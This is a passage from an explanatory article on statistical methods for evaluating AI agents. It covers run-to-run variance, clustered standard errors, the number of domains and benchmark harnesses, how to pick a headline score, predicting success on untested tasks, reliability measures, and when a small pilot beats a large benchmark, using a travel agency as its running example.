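where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variation in the agent's chance of success between tasks and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average variation between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second term. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

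The limit can be lower for real agents. GPT-6 Astra did some ShellBench tasks reliably and almost never did others, and its results imply that only about 37% of the variance came from differences between runs. Compared with running each of 100 tasks once, running each three times would therefore cut the variance by about 25%. Using the same 300 attempts to run 300 tasks once each would cut it by 67%.

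Repeated runs are more useful for comparing versions of an agent on particular tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between agent configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in scores on three tasks, and the rest was noise between runs. Given that split, averaging five runs per configuration would raise the share explained by configuration to about 76%.

Repeated runs of the same task give correlated results, so an evaluator should not count five runs on each of 50 tasks as 250 independent results. Results on tasks from one template are also correlated, because an agent that can cancel one hotel room can probably cancel another. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which accounts for the correlations between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple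 one.

Suppose the 50 tasks above come from ten templates, with five tasks each and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template. The margin of error grows from 14 points to 24, the same as for about 17 independent tasks. With only ten templates, even a 24-point margin is somewhat too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors, paired comparisons and sample sizes from a table of task results.

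### How many domains?

More tasks can't make up for a small number of domains either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, the score of the 7B agent trained in BabyAI changed by −18.3, −1.8, +5.6 and +1.6 points in four unseen environments, an average of −3.2. If these environments are a sample of all those where someone might use the agent, the standard error is 5.3 points. With only four values, a 95% interval based on the *t* distribution extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction, from roughly −20 to +14, so the training could have helped or harmed the agent's average performance elsewhere.

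Running thousands more tasks in these four environments would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between environments. Without WebShop, the average would be +1.8. If other environments vary as much as these do, the evaluator would need about 20 of them to cut the margin of error to 5 points.

Even this interval is only a rough guide. The four environments are not a random sample, and the calculation assumes that changes follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when one value is so far from the rest. If the developer cares only about these four environments, the interval is irrelevant, and the uncertainty comes only from the tasks and training runs.

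Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the same problem for rankings of models. They used 29,923 attempts from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a ranking would hold up with new tasks and harnesses. For one benchmark with $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MT}}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MH}}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_T n_H}}$$

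Here $\sigma^2_M$ measures lasting differences between models. The next two terms measure how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task and from harness to harness, and $\sigma^2_e$ covers everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does not change the harness term. If $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is as large as $\sigma^2_M$ and there is only one harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5.

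Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks to any of the nine benchmarks would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would instead raise reliability for rankings across varied tasks from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

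These are projections from a statistical model, and each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between rankings from different harnesses is 0.15, but its 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

The problem is much smaller for a buyer who will use a finished product. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. However, Hardy and colleagues found that the scores were much less reliable than the rankings. The travel agency has set a target of 60%, so it needs a reliable score as well as a reliable ranking.

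### Choosing the main figure

Suppose the agency also sets aside train and ferry sites and compares its agent (A) with a competitor (B). Both attempt 300 hotel tasks, 60 train tasks and 40 ferry tasks, with the agency's mix of difficulties in each domain.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 46% | 40% |
| Trains | 50% | 45% |
| Ferries | 20% | 40% |
| Average over all tasks | 44% | 41% |
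| Average with equal weight per domain | 39% | 42% |
| Worst domain | 20% | 40% |

The average over all tasks favours A because most tasks involve hotels. That average is appropriate if three quarters of the agency's requests also involve hotels, but not if the test has more hotel tasks only because they were easier to write. Weighting each domain equally keeps the number of tasks written for a domain from determining its influence on the average. This suits a developer who doesn't know which domains customers will use the agent in, but it makes the average noisier because the 40 ferry tasks count as much as the 300 hotel tasks.

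A worst-case score suits someone who needs acceptable performance everywhere. It tends to be too low when there are many small groups of tasks, because the lowest score is partly due to bad luck. If an agent has a true success rate of 50% in each of 12 groups of 20 tasks, its lowest score will average about 32%. Retesting the agent on new tasks from the lowest-scoring group corrects this.

Every report should include the full grid of domains and buckets, with the number of tasks and an interval for each cell, so that readers can apply their own weights. The evaluator should still name one main number in advance, or readers will pick whichever cell supports their view. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that rankings and deployment decisions vary with the task sample, the difficulty mix, the running conditions, the judge and how the holdout is built, so a report should describe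 all of these next to the grid.

### Predicting results on untested tasks

A full grid is expensive, so several researchers have tried to predict how an agent will do on tasks it has never attempted. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use a language model to rate what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding of other people's beliefs. The ratings follow written rubrics and run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's results on the rated questions then give it an ability profile on the same scales.

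For example, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profiles predict failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. An average of the four abilities would not show this gap. One of the scales is volume, which separates long tasks from ones that need more skill. Ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one, but they need no more mathematical skill.

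Zhou and colleagues turn such ratings into a probability of success by training a separate prediction program for each model. Across 15 language models and 63 kinds of task, these programs predicted success better than methods that used only the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. But the researchers tested models on written questions, and an agent can also fail by clicking the wrong button or losing track of its work.

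Ge and colleagues' predictions for coding agents held up moderately well on benchmarks left out of training. On SWE-bench Pro, the predictions had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for a baseline that used only each model's average success rate. On GSO, a set of tasks about making programs faster, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.64.

AUC measures only how well the predictions rank successes above failures. Predictions with an AUC of 0.74 could still imply an overall success rate of 80% when the agent's actual rate is 50%, so an evaluator shouldn't report them as a success rate.

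IRT can also shorten a test. *Adaptive testing* picks each new task based on the results so far, usually one the agent has about a 50% chance of completing. A task with a 95% chance of success gives only about a fifth as much information about ability. Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with new combinations of familiar models and harnesses. Their estimate before any testing was about as accurate as one based on ten random tasks, but the advantage was gone after about 40 tasks. The approach needs other agents' results to estimate task difficulty, and the travel agency has no such results for hotel sites. It also can't make a starting estimate for a model or harness missing from its data.

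### Measuring more than success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of how far a user can depend on an agent, in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same result, follow similar steps and cost about the same
- **Robustness:** whether success survives reworded requests, tool failures and changes such as renamed data fields
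- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

To measure how consistent results are, they run each task five times and average $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ across tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. With so few runs, it is also biased upward. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2, although the correct score is 0.

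Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an outside check. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their success rate. But on GAIA, they were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, which an agent must do to ask for help at the right time.

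The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time. The results come from two benchmarks with one harness each, so they may not apply to other products.

Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, since this alters the agent's behaviour and can increase the differences between tasks. The agency should test with the settings it will use for customers.

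### When is a small pilot better?

An evaluator who runs a pilot on real work doesn't have to guess how much a test's tasks differ from the job. Suppose the agency had relied on a 1,000-task airline benchmark. It would have measured a score of about 76%, with a margin of error under 3 points, but the agent's true success rate on the agency's hotel requests is 46%. A pilot with 50 randomly chosen hotel requests would estimate that 46% rate directly, with a margin of about 14 points.

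A pilot is therefore the better choice for one company with one kind of work, especially if staff can check each result before it takes effect. The agency should draw the requests at random from its normal queue, because volunteers tend to bring tasks they expect the agent to do well. It should also record how long staff spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

A small pilot can't rule out rare, serious errors. If an agent handles 30 requests without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests without a serious error. If the agent could make mistakes that can't be undone, such as paying the wrong account, the pilot should start on a copy of the booking system. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real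 use, with stricter requirements if nobody will check its work. They point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised.

The larger test is worth running when the agency has a dozen agents to compare, because staff can't check all of their work on live requests. It is also the better choice if the agency plans to expand to trains and ferries, since a hotel pilot covers only one domain.
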